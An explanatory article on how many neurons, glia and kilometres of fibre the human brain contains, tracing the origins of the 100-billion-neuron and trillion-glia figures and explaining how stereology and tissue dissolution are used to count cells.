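# How much wiring the human brain contains, and why neuron counts and fibre lengths are so poorly sourced

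## What are neurons and fibres, and why can nobody simply count them?

The human brain weighs about one and a half kilograms and consists of nerve cells, the cells that support them, and blood vessels. Textbooks and encyclopaedias usually summarise it in a few large numbers, such as how many billion nerve cells it contains and how many thousand kilometres of fibre connect them. Biologists use these numbers to compare species, and people who ask how much computing a brain does often start from them. All of the numbers are estimates from samples, since nobody has counted every cell or measured every fibre. How reliable such an estimate is depends a good deal on how the sampled tissue is laid out.

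### Cells, fibres and tissue

A neuron is a nerve cell. Its cell body contains the nucleus, and thin fibres of two kinds, dendrites and axons, grow out of it. Most of the fibres are dendrites, which branch and mainly receive signals. Usually one is the axon, which carries the neuron's own signal away and often branches on the way. The signal passes to another neuron at a contact called a synapse, usually on one of the receiving neuron's dendrites.

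Glia are the brain's support cells, not including the cells of blood vessels. Some glia make myelin, a pale, fatty sheath around some axons that speeds up conduction. Tissue that consists mostly of long axons, many of them myelinated, therefore looks white and is called white matter. Grey matter contains the cell bodies, the dendrites and the local axons. According to *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* (Liewald, Miller and colleagues, 2014), connections of up to a few millimetres stay inside the grey matter of the cortex, while axons between distant regions travel through the white matter.

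Most of the neurons in any count are in the cerebral cortex and the cerebellum. The cortex is a folded sheet of grey matter, roughly three millimetres thick, that covers the cerebrum, the large upper mass of the brain. Its most common neuron is the pyramidal cell, which sends one long dendrite towards the surface and several shorter ones sideways. The cerebellum is much smaller and sits at the back of the brain. Most of its neurons are granule cells, which are tiny and outnumber every other type of neuron in the brain.

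*A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) gives the closest look at how these parts fit together. It describes a cubic millimetre of cortex that surgeons removed from a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy to reach diseased tissue underneath. The researchers cut it into more than 5,000 slices, photographed each slice with an electron microscope and used software to rebuild the cells in three dimensions. They found about 150 million synapses and 57,180 cells, including 16,087 neurons, 32,315 glia and about 8,100 blood vessel cells. Leaving out the fluid between cells and the myelin itself, most of this volume was fibre. Axons without myelin took up 40% and dendrites 26%, while cell bodies took up only about 9%.

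Counting neurons is therefore a different task from measuring their wiring. Each neuron has one compact cell body with one nucleus, which an observer can count. Its fibres wind among those of thousands of other cells, so an observer must either trace them or find another way to measure their length.

### How large is everything?

Cell bodies are best measured in micrometres, or thousandths of a millimetre. Dividing the volume that cell bodies occupy in Shapson-Coe and colleagues' sample by the number of neurons and glia implies an average cell body about 15 micrometres across. Pyramidal cells are larger and granule cells smaller, but cell bodies are on the order of ten micrometres across, and an ordinary light microscope easily shows objects of that size.

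Fibres are much thinner. Liewald and colleagues measured myelinated axons in the white matter of three human brains and found inner diameters from 0.16 to 9 micrometres, with most of the average diameters below 1 micrometre. Axons in grey matter can be as thin as 0.1 micrometres. A conventional light microscope blurs together things less than about 0.2 micrometres apart, so reliably tracing every fibre in a dense tangle has so far mostly required electron microscopes.

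Lengths vary even more than widths. *Transmitting fibers in the brain*, a web page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the prospects of artificial intelligence, puts the average local connection at 680 micrometres and the average long-range one at several centimetres. It assumes about 10 centimetres for axons that cross between the two halves of the cerebrum. If such an axon is 0.6 micrometres wide, it is about 170,000 times longer than it is thick. A garden hose with the same proportions would be more than three kilometres long. Small cells can have long fibres too. A granule cell has three to five dendrites of about 15 micrometres each, but its axon climbs to the surface layer of the cerebellum and splits into a T whose crossbar is about 6 millimetres long.

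### Most of the neurons are in a tenth of the brain

Neurons are spread very unevenly through the brain, so a sample from one place can't be used to estimate the total. In *The Human Brain in Numbers*, the neuroscientist Herculano-Houzel (2009) gives masses and neuron counts for the main parts of the brain, taken from a study of men's brains which also produced the 86 billion figure. The table's row for the remaining parts and its last column are calculated from her numbers by subtraction and division.

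| Part of the brain | Mass | Share of mass | Neurons | Share of neurons | Neurons per gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex with the white matter beneath it | 1,233 g | 82% | 16 billion | 19% | 13 million |
| Cerebellum | 154 g | 10% | 69 billion | 80% | 450 million |
| Everything else | 121 g | 8% | about 1 billion | about 1% | under 10 million |
| Whole brain | 1,508 g | 100% | 86 billion | 100% | 57 million |

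These counts are estimates, but the imbalance is too large for any plausible error to remove. A gram of cerebellum contains about 35 times as many neurons as a gram of cortex with its white matter, and two or three grams of cerebellum contain as many as all the tissue in the "everything else" row. An anatomist who cuts slightly to the wrong side of the border between the cerebellum and the brainstem can therefore noticeably change the brainstem count. A 10% error in the cerebellum count changes the total for the whole brain by about 7 billion neurons, while the same percentage error in the cortex count changes it by 1.6 billion.

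The ratio of glia to neurons varies widely between brain regions, so a ratio from one region is a poor guide to the brain as a whole. Herculano-Houzel gives 85 billion non-neuronal cells for the whole brain, almost exactly one per neuron. Glia outnumbered neurons two to one in the cubic millimetre of cortex, but neurons outnumber glia many times over in the cerebellum.

### What a full count would take

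A person counting one neuron per second, day and night, would need about 2,700 years to reach 86 billion. Machines can count faster, and fairly coarse images would be enough to count cell bodies alone. Tracing the wiring requires finer images, which makes the task much larger.

Imaging the cubic millimetre of human cortex took 326 days, according to *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024), which puts the volume of a human brain at 1.2 million cubic millimetres. At that pace, imaging the whole brain would take about a million years. The same paper estimates that 400 cheaper microscopes, costing $100 million in total, would take roughly 9,000 years. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) estimates that finishing within a decade would take about 50,000 microscopes.

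The pictures also have to go somewhere. The data for the single cubic millimetre fill 1.4 petabytes, and Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that a whole human brain would need 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. (A zettabyte is a million petabytes.)

Then somebody has to trace the fibres. *SynEM, automated synapse detection for connectomics* puts outlining them by hand at 200 to 400 hours per millimetre, and gives at least 4 kilometres of axon and about 1 kilometre of dendrite in one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. Outlining all of that by hand would take at least a billion hours, for a piece of tissue the size of a large grain of sand. Software now does the tracing, but it cuts some fibres in two and fuses neighbours that merely touch, so people check the result. In the human sample, Shapson-Coe and colleagues corrected 104 of roughly 16,000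 neurons, and each needed about 760 corrections on average.

The largest nervous system that anyone has mapped completely, neuron by neuron, belongs to a male fruit fly. It has 166,700 neurons, and the map, published in 2026, took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, from the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge. At the same rate, mapping 86 billion neurons would take about 23 million years of labour. That estimate is surely too low, because it assumes that a human neuron is no harder to check than a fly's. However, Zanichelli and colleagues report that recent AI methods make at least ten times fewer errors of some important kinds, so human labour may well be the first of these obstacles to shrink. They see no fundamental barrier to mapping a mammal's brain. For now, though, the largest piece of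 human brain that anyone has imaged finely enough to see its synapses is less than a millionth of the whole.

### Density times volume

What people do instead is familiar from blood tests. The mathematician Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, gives the example of red blood cells. A litre of blood contains around 5 trillion of them and a person has around 5 litres of blood, so a person has around 25 trillion red blood cells. The general form is

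total = density × volume,

where density means the number of cells per unit of volume. It works just as well for wiring. In that case the density is a length density, the length of fibre per unit volume of tissue (kilometres per cubic millimetre, for example), and the total is a length.

The method works for blood because one drop is much like another. It is easy to see what happens when one treats the brain the same way. Shapson-Coe and colleagues found about 16,000 neurons per cubic millimetre in their piece of cortex. Multiply by 1.2 million cubic millimetres and the human brain has 19 billion neurons, less than a quarter of the usual figure, because the sample contained no cerebellum. The remedy is to split the brain into regions that are each reasonably uniform, find a density and a volume for each, and add up the products:

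N = d₁V₁ + d₂V₂ + d₃V₃ + …

Here N is the total, and each pair of d and V is the density and volume of one region. If either the density or the volume is 10% too high, that region's contribution is also 10% too high, and no later step in the calculation corrects the error.

Density is hard to establish even within one region of one species. The 16,000 per cubic millimetre is about a third lower than an earlier estimate for the same part of the human cortex, the temporal lobe. *Of mice and men*, a comparison of the two species, gives about 25,700 for human temporal cortex and about 137,600 for the mouse, so using a mouse density for a human brain would give a figure at least five times too high. Part of the difference between the human figures may reflect real variation between people or between patches of cortex, but a single sample isn't enough to tell which.

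Another way to get a total is to count the neurons in a small fraction of the tissue and scale up. If a researcher turns a whole brain region into an even liquid and counts 40,000 neurons in one millionth of it, the region had 40 billion. Mixing destroys the tissue, but it means that the uneven spread of neurons no longer matters. The result still depends on how even the liquid is and how well the researcher knows what fraction they counted.

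### One brain, the average brain, and the differences between brains

"How many neurons does the human brain have?" can mean at least three things. It can be about one particular brain, in which case the only uncertainty is in the measurement. It can be about the average over all people, and then the uncertainty also depends on how many brains have been measured and whose they were. Or it can be about how much people differ from one another. A very careful count of one brain answers the first question but provides almost no information about the other two.

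Brain weights illustrate this well, because a scale can accurately measure any one brain. Goriely lists five, from women aged 71 to 84: 1,014, 1,289, 1,364, 1,386 and 1,403 grams. Their mean, or ordinary average, is 1,291 grams. The standard deviation describes how far individual values typically lie from the mean. Calculating it means squaring each brain's distance from the mean, adding up the squares, dividing by one less than the number of brains and taking the square root. Here it is about 161 grams, largely because one brain is much lighter than the others. The standard deviation estimates how much people differ, and measuring more brains would make that estimate more reliable but not systematically smaller.

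A confidence interval concerns the average over everybody, including the people nobody measured. For a mean m, a standard deviation s and n brains, the 95% confidence interval is

m ± t × s / √n,

where t is a number from a standard table that allows for small samples (2.776 for five brains, 3.182 for four). For the five weights this gives 1,291 ± 200 grams, or roughly 1,090 to 1,490. If many researchers each weighed five brains and calculated such an interval, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true average. That holds only if they picked the brains at random from the population they wanted to describe, and if weights in that population roughly follow a bell curve. People often misread the interval as the range in which 95% of individuals fall, which is a different and usually much wider range. Because n stands under a square root, halving the interval takes about four times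 as many brains.

Neuron counts are harder to interpret than weights because no instrument measures the number of neurons directly, as a scale measures weight. When the counts for two brains differ, the brains themselves may differ, or the method may have produced a different result on a different day, and the standard deviation includes both kinds of variation. Herculano-Houzel puts the variation within a species at roughly 10 to 50%, so real differences between people could be large. A researcher has to measure the same brain more than once to separate those differences from measurement error.

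### The figures in circulation

Many textbooks and review articles give the human brain 100 billion neurons. Most newer accounts give 86 billion; Gawrylewski's *The brain, solved* (*Scientific American*, September 2026) has "upward of 86 billion neurons". AI Impacts puts the length of myelinated fibre at 150,000 to 180,000 kilometres, and the length of all axons and dendrites together at about 850,000 kilometres, a little more than twice the distance to the Moon.

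## Where did the figure of 100 billion neurons come from?

Researchers estimated cell numbers in parts of the human brain for more than a century before anyone published a direct count for a whole brain, in 2009. The figure of 100 billion neurons became standard during that time. In Eyewire's *How do we know that there are 100 billion neurons*, the neuroscientist Bradley Voytek says that apparently no one knows where it came from. That seems to be true of the round number, but some other estimates were based on actual counts, and one from 1988 came within about a billion of the 86 billion given in most newer accounts.

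### From 3 billion to a trillion

The earliest totals were far too low. FunFactz, a trivia website and a weak source, lists 3 billion neurons for 1895. An old newspaper item, *Human Brain Is Heaviest*, credits a Professor Donaldson with about 11.2 billion nerve cells for the entire nervous system. The cerebellum alone has about 69 billion neurons, so these totals must have left out most of its granule cells. Early totals could also be calculated from someone else's samples. Schröder (1900) reviewed *The Total Number of Functional Cells in the Cerebral Cortex of Man*, in which Helen Bradford Thompson calculated a total for the cortex from Karl Hammarberg's data.

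By the 1980s the estimates had risen and spread much further apart. *The Control of Neuron Number* (Williams and Herrup, 1988), a review of what determines how many neurons an animal has, gave the published range for the human brain as 10 billion to 1 trillion. According to Neuroscientifically Challenged, a neuroscience website, the 1985 edition of the standard textbook *Principles of Neural Science* also gave a figure of about 1 trillion.

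Williams and Herrup attributed nearly all of this hundredfold range to one type of cell, the granule cell of the cerebellum, and traced the problem to a study that Braitenberg and Atwood published in 1958. Arithmetic supports them. *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain* (Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2009), the study behind the 86 billion figure, lists estimates for the cortex from 3 billion to 26 billion, a gap of only 23 billion neurons. A total of 1 trillion would require more than 900 billion neurons outside the cortex, and only in the cerebellum are neurons packed densely enough to make that even conceivable. A total of 10 billion would leave almost no neurons for the cerebellum.

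One hundred billion is ten times the bottom of the range and a tenth of the top. Perhaps people chose it only because that made it a sensible order of magnitude for a quantity nobody could measure precisely, but no one seems to have documented the choice.

The earliest prominent statement of the figure that later critics have found came in 1979 from the neurobiologist David Hubel, who received a Nobel Prize two years later. Sources differ on his wording. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Numbers under review* (2012), an article in a Brazilian science magazine, reports that he said the brain contains 100 billion neurons and 1 trillion glial cells. A 2012 paper by the neuroscientist Roberto Lent and his colleagues, which Michael Palij of New York University quoted in a mailing-list exchange with Esterson (2012), gives his words as "100 billion to 200 billion neurons and perhaps 10 times as many glial cells".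 If the longer quotation is accurate, people who repeated the figure kept only the low end of Hubel's range and left out his "perhaps".

The number then spread quickly. Palij found 100 billion in Richard Thompson's *The Brain*, published in 1985, the same year as the textbook that gave a trillion. Hypertextbook's *Number of Neurons in a Human Brain*, a collection of quotations from reference works, quotes the same figure from a popular book of 1987. A school health textbook of 1989 has "nearly 100 billion cells", which isn't quite the same claim. FunFactz dates the switch from a trillion to 100 billion to around 1991. That fits *Principles of Neural Science*, which gave 100 billion by its 2000 edition, as Herculano-Houzel notes. But the *World Book* encyclopaedia still gave a range of 10 billion to 100 billion in 2001.

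### Adding up the parts

While textbooks were settling on a round number, Williams and Herrup took the more laborious route of adding up what others had counted. They did no counting of their own. For the telencephalon, which is the cortex together with some structures deep inside the cerebrum, they used work that Shariff published in 1953. For the granule cells of the cerebellum they used a 1975 study by Lange. The remainder was the brainstem and spinal cord. For an average brain of 1,350 grams the sum was

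12 to 15 billion + 70 billion + under 1 billion ≈ 85 billion.

Williams and Herrup later raised their total to 95 to 100 billion because of a newer study of the cortex. The change appears in a note in the web edition of their review, last revised in September 2001. In 1997 Pakkenberg and Gundersen had found an average of about 21 billion neurons in the neocortex, which makes up most of the human cortex. They used the optical disector, a form of stereology in which an observer counts cells inside small, systematically placed boxes within thick sections. Williams and Herrup then allowed another 5 to 8 billion for other parts of the forebrain, mainly the hippocampal region, the basal ganglia and the thalamus. The new total adds up only if they kept their earlier figure of 70 billion for the cerebellum.

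They considered another result of the 1997 study more important. Healthy adults of normal intelligence had from 15 to 31 billion neurons in the neocortex, and that difference of 16 billion is larger than the entire revision.

The newer component counts may not have been better than the old ones. Herculano-Houzel added up the counts available in 2009, 21 to 26 billion for the cortex and 101 billion for the cerebellum, and got more than 120 billion. The table compares these sums, in billions, with the count her group published the same year.

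| Estimate | Cortex and forebrain | Cerebellum | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Herrup, 1988 | 12–15 | 70 | under 1 | about 85 |
| The same, revised by 2001 | 21, plus 5–8 | 70 (implied) | under 1 (implied) | 95–100 |
| Newer partial counts, added up by Herculano-Houzel | 21–26 | 101 | not included | over 120 |
| Direct count by Azevedo and colleagues | 16 | 69 | about 1 | 86 |

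With each new study of a part of the brain, the sum of the estimates for the parts moved further from the later whole-brain count. The allowance of 5 to 8 billion looks particularly doubtful, since Azevedo and colleagues found fewer than 1 billion neurons in the basal ganglia, thalamus and most of the brainstem combined. Their staining method misses some neurons there, but probably not billions.

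The revised estimate has nevertheless remained in circulation. *Control of Neuron Number and Stereology*, a page on Williams's website Nervenet, rounds it up to "about 100 billion". BioNumbers, a reference database of biological quantities at Harvard, also lists 100 billion for the human brain. The entry gives a 1997 article by Pakkenberg and colleagues as its "primary source", but the explanation underneath matches the note in the web edition of the 1988 review almost word for word, including the allowance for the rest of the forebrain. The figure in the entry is therefore a measurement of the cortex plus an allowance, although it looks like a measurement of the whole brain.

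### "Everybody knows, every book says so"

In the late 1990s, Lent was writing a neuroscience textbook for Brazilian students and wanted a livelier title than the usual technical one. He called it *One Hundred Billion Neurons*, and it came out in 2000. By his account in IBE-UNESCO's *How many neurons do we have and why does this matter*, a postdoctoral researcher in his laboratory then asked what evidence there was for the number. Pesquisa FAPESP attributes the question to Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who had collaborated on the book, and reports that Lent replied, "Look, everybody knows, every book says so."

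Herculano-Houzel came to the question after surveying about 2,200 people in Brazil on 95 statements about the brain. Almost 60% of them accepted that we use only 10% of it. This belief may have come from the textbook claim that neurons make up only a tenth of the brain's cells, because if only neurons do the thinking, the other nine tenths would seem to be idle. She looked for the original source of the cell numbers and couldn't find one. The link between the textbook claim and the myth is a guess, and in BrainFacts' *How Many Neurons Are in the Brain?* (2018) she says she still doesn't know where the myth came from.

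In 2007, Herculano-Houzel and Lent informally surveyed senior neuroscientists. Most believed that the numbers were already established, at about 100 billion neurons and ten times as many glia, but none could cite an original reference. The survey is unpublished, and Herculano-Houzel doesn't say how many people they asked, so it is better evidence of how experts came to hold the belief than of how many held it. In the BrainFacts interview, she compares the process to a game of telephone in which everybody assumed that somebody else had done the counting.

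Lent and his colleagues searched the literature and found no sound experimental evidence for the figure of 100 billion, only estimates that varied between 75 and 125 billion. Lent and a colleague later developed the counting method that produced the figure of 86 billion. For the second edition of the textbook, in 2010, Lent kept the title but added a question mark. He was also cautious about the new figure because it came from only four brains, all from men aged 50 to 71. He told Pesquisa FAPESP that people in their twenties might have 100 billion neurons and lose some later.

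### Did the figure really have no source?

The figure of 100 billion did not come from a count of neurons in a whole human brain, since Herculano-Houzel knows of no direct estimate before 2009. It doesn't seem to come from adding up partial counts either. The calculation that BioNumbers relies on uses a 1997 study of the cortex, but the figure had already been in print for at least a dozen years by then, so that calculation can't be its origin.

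Better estimates were available, however. Neuroscientifically Challenged mentions an appraisal from 1986 that gave 70 to 80 billion neurons. The estimate of 85 billion followed in 1988, in a widely read review journal, with a citation for each of its two large components. Herculano-Houzel calls it a reasonable approximation. Palij noticed that the 2012 paper by Lent and his colleagues, which describes 100 billion as a "magic number", cites the 1988 review on another matter but doesn't mention its estimate. He also objected to the word "dogma", because a range of estimates had been published all along. He has a point about the specialist literature, but the scientists in the 2007 survey evidently hadn't absorbed that range.

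The match between 85 and 86 billion is partly luck. The 1988 sum was for a brain of 1,350 grams, but the brains in the 2009 study weighed 1,509 grams on average. If neuron numbers grow in proportion to brain weight, the older estimate comes to about 95 billion for a brain of that size, roughly 10% more than Azevedo and colleagues found. We can't say exactly how well the two estimates agree without knowing whether that proportion holds from one person to the next. A 10% difference would still be very good for a sum whose main parts were more than twenty years apart.

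The figure of 100 billion wasn't a bad guess. It is the midpoint of the 75 to 125 billion that Azevedo and colleagues inferred from partial counts, and about 16% above their own result. That result is uncertain too, and Goriely argues that the evidence allows anything from 61 to 99 billion. Herculano-Houzel told Pesquisa FAPESP that the difference of 14 billion is not small, because it equals all the neurons in a baboon's brain. This is a fair comparison between species, but the difference matters less as a correction to what is known about people, since two healthy adults can differ by more than that in the neocortex alone. Textbooks gave the figure without a reference or a margin of error. It would have been defensible as "roughly 100 billion" with a citation to the 1988 review.

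### The trillion glia

The other half of the sentence, that the brain has ten glia for every neuron, is not defensible in the same way. *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells in the human brain* (von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel, 2016) reviews 150 years of cell counting and finds that scientists believed for about half a century that the brain had 1 trillion glia. According to the review, the evidence from stained tissue throughout that time supported a ratio of about one to one and a total of 40 to 130 billion glia. The accepted number was therefore at least seven times too high, and published data already contradicted it. The 1986 appraisal, for instance, put glia at 40 to 50 billion, well below its own figure for neurons.

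Some versions were more extreme. *Principles of Neural Science* gave a ratio of 10 to 50 glial cells per neuron. With the 1985 edition's figure of 1 trillion neurons, that ratio implies 10 to 50 trillion glia in a brain of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. Even if neurons took up no space, each glial cell would have a cube only about 5 micrometres on a side at the low end and less than 3 at the high end, whereas a typical cell body is around 10 micrometres across.

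The ten-to-one ratio of glia to neurons probably arose when somebody took a ratio that holds in one part of the brain and applied it to the whole. Ten to one is about right for some tissue below the cortex. A 1988 study that Herculano-Houzel cites found 17 glia per neuron in the thalamus and 12 in the ventral pallidum, a small region deep in the cerebrum. Those measurements came too late to be the source, but earlier microscopists would have been looking at the same kind of tissue. Nineteenth-century anatomists had also imagined glia as putty that filled the apparently large gaps between neurons, which may have made a huge number of glia easy to believe. We now know that axons and dendrites occupy most of those gaps.

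Once separate counts existed for the cortex and the cerebellum, anyone could have checked the figure of a trillion glia by subtraction, as Azevedo and colleagues eventually did. The cortex has at most 39 billion glia by the stereological count they cite, and the cerebellum has fewer than 4 billion. Their argument leaves out the white matter of the cerebrum, where they counted about 20 billion non-neuronal cells on each side. Even with those cells included, more than 900 billion glia would have to fit into the remaining 8% of the brain, at about 7.5 billion per gram, which is 17 times the density of neurons in the cerebellum.

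Not every expert was persuaded. In Scientific American's *Know Your Neurons*, Ben Barres of Stanford University, who was then writing the sections on glia for the next edition of *Principles of Neural Science*, agreed that nobody had rigorously established the ratio. But he was convinced that glia make up at least 80% of the brain's cells, or four for every neuron, because of how the amount of DNA changes as the brain develops. Each cell nucleus contains a known amount of DNA, so such measurements are a reasonable way to estimate the total number of cells. They don't distinguish neurons from glia, however, so the 80% must also depend on an assumption about which cells are still multiplying at what age. Direct counts of stained cells don't need that assumption, so they are stronger evidence than his calculation.

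Those counts now agree fairly well. Azevedo and colleagues found about one non-neuronal cell per neuron, but their count includes blood vessel cells. In the BrainFacts interview, Herculano-Houzel says these are probably around 20% of the non-neuronal total, which would leave about 68 billion glia, or 0.8 per neuron. The regional ratios were 11.35 non-neuronal cells per neuron in the thalamus, basal ganglia and brainstem, 1.48 in the cortical grey matter and 0.23 in the cerebellum. *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex* (2026) used a different method, counting cells directly in three-dimensional images, and got nearly the same result for human cortex, 1.5 glia per neuron. It found 0.4 in the mouse.

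The ratio for the cerebellum is less certain. A ratio of 0.23 corresponds to 16 billion non-neuronal cells, four times the upper limit of 4 billion glia from the earlier stereological study, and blood vessels probably don't explain all of the difference. The lower number would only reduce the whole-brain ratio further, so the dispute doesn't affect the case against the trillion figure.

A human cortex has more glia per neuron than a mouse's because neurons thin out in larger brains, while the density of glia in each region hardly changes with the size of the animal. People have sometimes taken the high ratio as a mark of intelligence, but this explanation is simpler. Pinto-Duarte, Bogue and colleagues (2025) compared several regions across mammals in *Conservation of glial density and cell-type ratios within a brain region*. In the front part of the piriform cortex, which processes smell,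 they found about 43,500 glia per cubic millimetre in nine species, and the human tissue fell on the same line as the mouse's. The rear part had 27,000, and the entorhinal cortex, which is involved in navigation, had 11,000.

For the neocortex they turn this into a formula. Earlier studies had found about 21,000 glia per cubic millimetre in several species, and about 100,000 neurons under each square millimetre of surface however thick the cortex is. If T is the thickness in millimetres, then

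glia per neuron = (21,000 × T) / 100,000 = 0.21 × T.

Cortical thickness grows roughly as the fourth root of brain weight, so a brain 16 times heavier should have twice as many glia per neuron. Pinto-Duarte and colleagues found the same fourth-root trend in published data from primates' prefrontal cortex and in the ratio of glia to one type of neuron in the cerebellum. The formula's constants are less convincing than the trend, because for the human cortex, which is about 3 millimetres thick, they give 0.6 glia per neuron, less than half of what people have counted. At least one of the two constants must be wrong for humans. The glial density is a candidate, since the cubic millimetre of human cortex that Shapson-Coe and colleagues mapped contained about 32,000 glia.

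Whales are a harder test of the link between brain size and the ratio of non-neuronal cells to neurons. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (2025) reports 17.6 non-neuronal cells per neuron in the grey matter of the whale's cortex, about twelve times the human ratio. If the ratio grew as the fourth root of brain size, the whale would need a 30-tonne brain, some 20,000 times as large as ours and heavier than the rest of its body. The study instead attributes the high ratio to the low density of neurons, with brain size relevant only insofar as it correlates with that density. Both explanations hold that glial density stays roughly constant, but only the one based on neuron density is consistent with the whale data.

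## How are neurons counted, and what can each method get wrong?

Researchers count neurons either in thin slices of brain (sections) under a microscope or in a liquid made by dissolving the tissue. Pakkenberg and Gundersen used sections for their 1997 count of the neocortex, while Azevedo and colleagues dissolved whole brains and estimated 86 billion neurons. Both methods scale up from a tiny sample, but they go wrong in different ways, which may explain some of the disagreement between published totals.

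### Why thin sections give too many cells

Counting every cell visible in a block of brain cut into sections 10 micrometres thick gives a total that is too high. The knife splits some cells, and each split cell appears in two neighbouring sections. The observer often can't tell a fragment from a whole cell, and so counts the same cell twice. The error grows as the sections get thinner or the cells get larger.

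In 1946 Abercrombie published a correction that became the usual remedy. Williams and Rakic (1988), in *Three-Dimensional Counting*, give it as

true number = count × T / (T + h),

where T is the thickness of the section and h is the average height of the cells, measured at right angles to the cut. The reasoning is easiest to follow if each cell has a single marker point, say its lowest point. Counting only cells whose marker lies inside the section would count every cell once, and those markers occupy a layer of thickness T. But part of a cell is also visible when its lowest point is up to a distance h below the section, so the cells that the observer actually sees have markers in a layer of thickness T + h. The correction is the ratio of the two thicknesses. If the section and the cells are both 10 micrometres high, the true number is half the count.

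The formula works only if the researcher knows h, the knife splits cells cleanly, the sections are equally thick and the observer recognises every fragment. Williams and Rakic doubted all four assumptions. Measuring h properly takes extra sections cut at right angles to the others, so most researchers used the cells' diameter instead. A knife can push a cell aside without splitting it, in which case the correction removes too many cells. Neighbouring sections can differ in thickness by up to 50%, and a small piece of a neuron may look like a glial cell. Abercrombie himself warned that his method would tend to give results 5 to 10% too high. Some of the other errors lower the result, so readers can't tell whether a corrected count is too high or too low.

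### Counting inside a box

Stereology replaces the correction with a sampling rule under which each cell can be counted only once. It starts with systematic random sampling. If a hemisphere yields 1,000 sections and there is time to examine 20, the researcher draws a random number from 1 to 50, takes that section and every fiftieth one after it. On each section, the researcher looks at places set by a grid with a random starting position. MBF Bioscience, a company that makes software for this work, describes the sample as a known fraction of the sections, of their area and of their thickness. Every part of the region has the same chance of being sampled, and the observer can't favour places where the cells are easy to see.

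The observer counts cells at each sampling site using the optical disector, a counting box inside a thick section. A strong lens brings only a very thin layer into focus, so cells appear and disappear as the observer moves the focus down. In Williams and Rakic's version, the box is 50 micrometres long, 50 wide and 25 deep, in a section about 40 micrometres thick. The observer doesn't count in the layers above and below the box, called guard zones, because the knife may have split cells or torn them out at the cut surfaces.

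Some cells straddle the sides of the box. The observer leaves out any cell that crosses the bottom, front or left side, and includes a cell that crosses only the top, right or back. If identical boxes filled the whole tissue, the observer would count every cell exactly once, whatever its size or shape. The rule is easy to misapply because the excluding planes extend beyond the box. Williams and Rakic wrongly excluded one of the cells in a diagram in their original article, and later published a correction.

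Dividing the number of cells by the total volume of the boxes gives their density. The researcher then needs the volume of the region, or reference volume, and usually gets it from the Cavalieri method: measure the region's area on equally spaced sections, add up the areas and multiply by the spacing. A quick way to measure the areas is to lay a grid of points over each section and count the points that fall on the region. If the sections are t apart, each point represents an area a, and P points fall on the region altogether, then

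V = t × a × P.

For example, if sections are 7 millimetres apart, each point represents 25 square millimetres, and 1,200 points fall on the region, the volume is 210,000 cubic millimetres, or 210 cubic centimetres. Multiplying the neuron density by the reference volume gives N, the number of neurons.

Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius (2014), in *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, give real values from the 1997 study, which covered 94 Danish adults. In men, the cortex of the frontal lobes had an average of 36.7 million neurons per cubic centimetre and a volume of 213 cubic centimetres, so

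N = 36.7 million × 213 ≈ 7.8 billion.

The same multiplication can be used to check published tables. It reproduces the totals that Walløe and colleagues list for the frontal, parietal and occipital lobes, but not for the temporal lobes. The men's temporal density of 59.8 million neurons per cubic centimetre and volume of 120 cubic centimetres give 7.2 billion neurons, but the listed total is 4.9 billion. The women's values give 5.2 billion, compared with a listed 4.3 billion. These gaps are too large to come from rounding or averaging, so at least one of the printed numbers is probably wrong. The densities are more likely to be wrong than the totals, because the women's listed totals for the four lobes add up to 19 billion, which matches the figure for the whole female neocortex. If the totals and volumes are right, the temporal density was about 41 or 42 million per cubic centimetre in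 both sexes.

### Errors in stereology

Tissue shrinks as researchers fix, dry and stain it. If it shrinks by 10% in every direction, its volume falls to 73% of what it was and its cell density rises by 37%, although the number of cells stays the same. Shrinkage doesn't affect the estimated total if the density and the volume describe the tissue in the same state, but multiplying a density from shrunken sections by the volume of the fresh brain would give a total 37% too high.

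The optical fractionator, a variant of the method, avoids this problem because it uses neither a density nor a volume. The researcher counts the cells in a known fraction of the tissue and divides the count by that fraction. If the sample covers one section in 50, a thousandth of the area of those sections and half their thickness, each counted cell represents 100,000 cells.

Uneven shrinkage is harder to deal with. In notes added to the 1988 article, Williams cites a 1999 study by Hatton and von Bartheld, which found that the core of a section can shrink much less than the tissue near its surfaces. The cells in the core are then less densely packed than the rest, so a counting box between two guard zones gives too low a number. Miller, Balaram and colleagues (2014) report in *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number* that their 50-micrometre sections of a chimpanzee's brain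 had shrunk to an average of 16.8 micrometres by the time of counting. They found no significant departure from an even distribution of cells through the depth of their counting boxes, but other laboratories can't assume the same of their own tissue.

The microscope can also distort the height of the box. According to Williams and Rakic, when there is air between the lens and the slide, the stage moves only 66% of the true vertical distance between two points. Someone who moved the stage by 25 micrometres and assumed the box was that high would be counting in a box 38 micrometres high, which holds about 50% more cells. Lenses that work in oil largely avoid this error.

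The count also depends on where the region's boundary is drawn. An outline 0.2 millimetres too tight leaves out about 7% of a cortex 3 millimetres thick. Neuron density also varies within the cortex, so a sample that over-represents one lobe gives a misleading average. In the Danish men, the occipital cortex had 66.9 million neurons per cubic centimetre, nearly twice as many as the frontal cortex. *Use of flow cytometry for high-throughput cell population estimates in brain tissue* describes stereology as best suited to small, uniform areas with clear boundaries, and less practical for mapping a whole large cortex in detail.

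The granule cell layer of the cerebellum is hard to count because it is thin, heavily folded and extremely dense, although its small-scale, repetitive structure should make counting easier. Neighbouring cells overlap under the microscope, and they are packed so tightly that observers count them in very small boxes. If a box is meant to be 10 micrometres high and is really 11, the estimate is 10% too high.

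### Dissolving the brain

Researchers were already grinding brain tissue into a liquid and counting the nuclei in the 1950s. The isotropic fractionator, which Herculano-Houzel and Lent published in 2005, added a stain that distinguishes neurons from other cells. "Isotropic" means the liquid is the same throughout, and a fractionator is a method of counting a known fraction of the whole.

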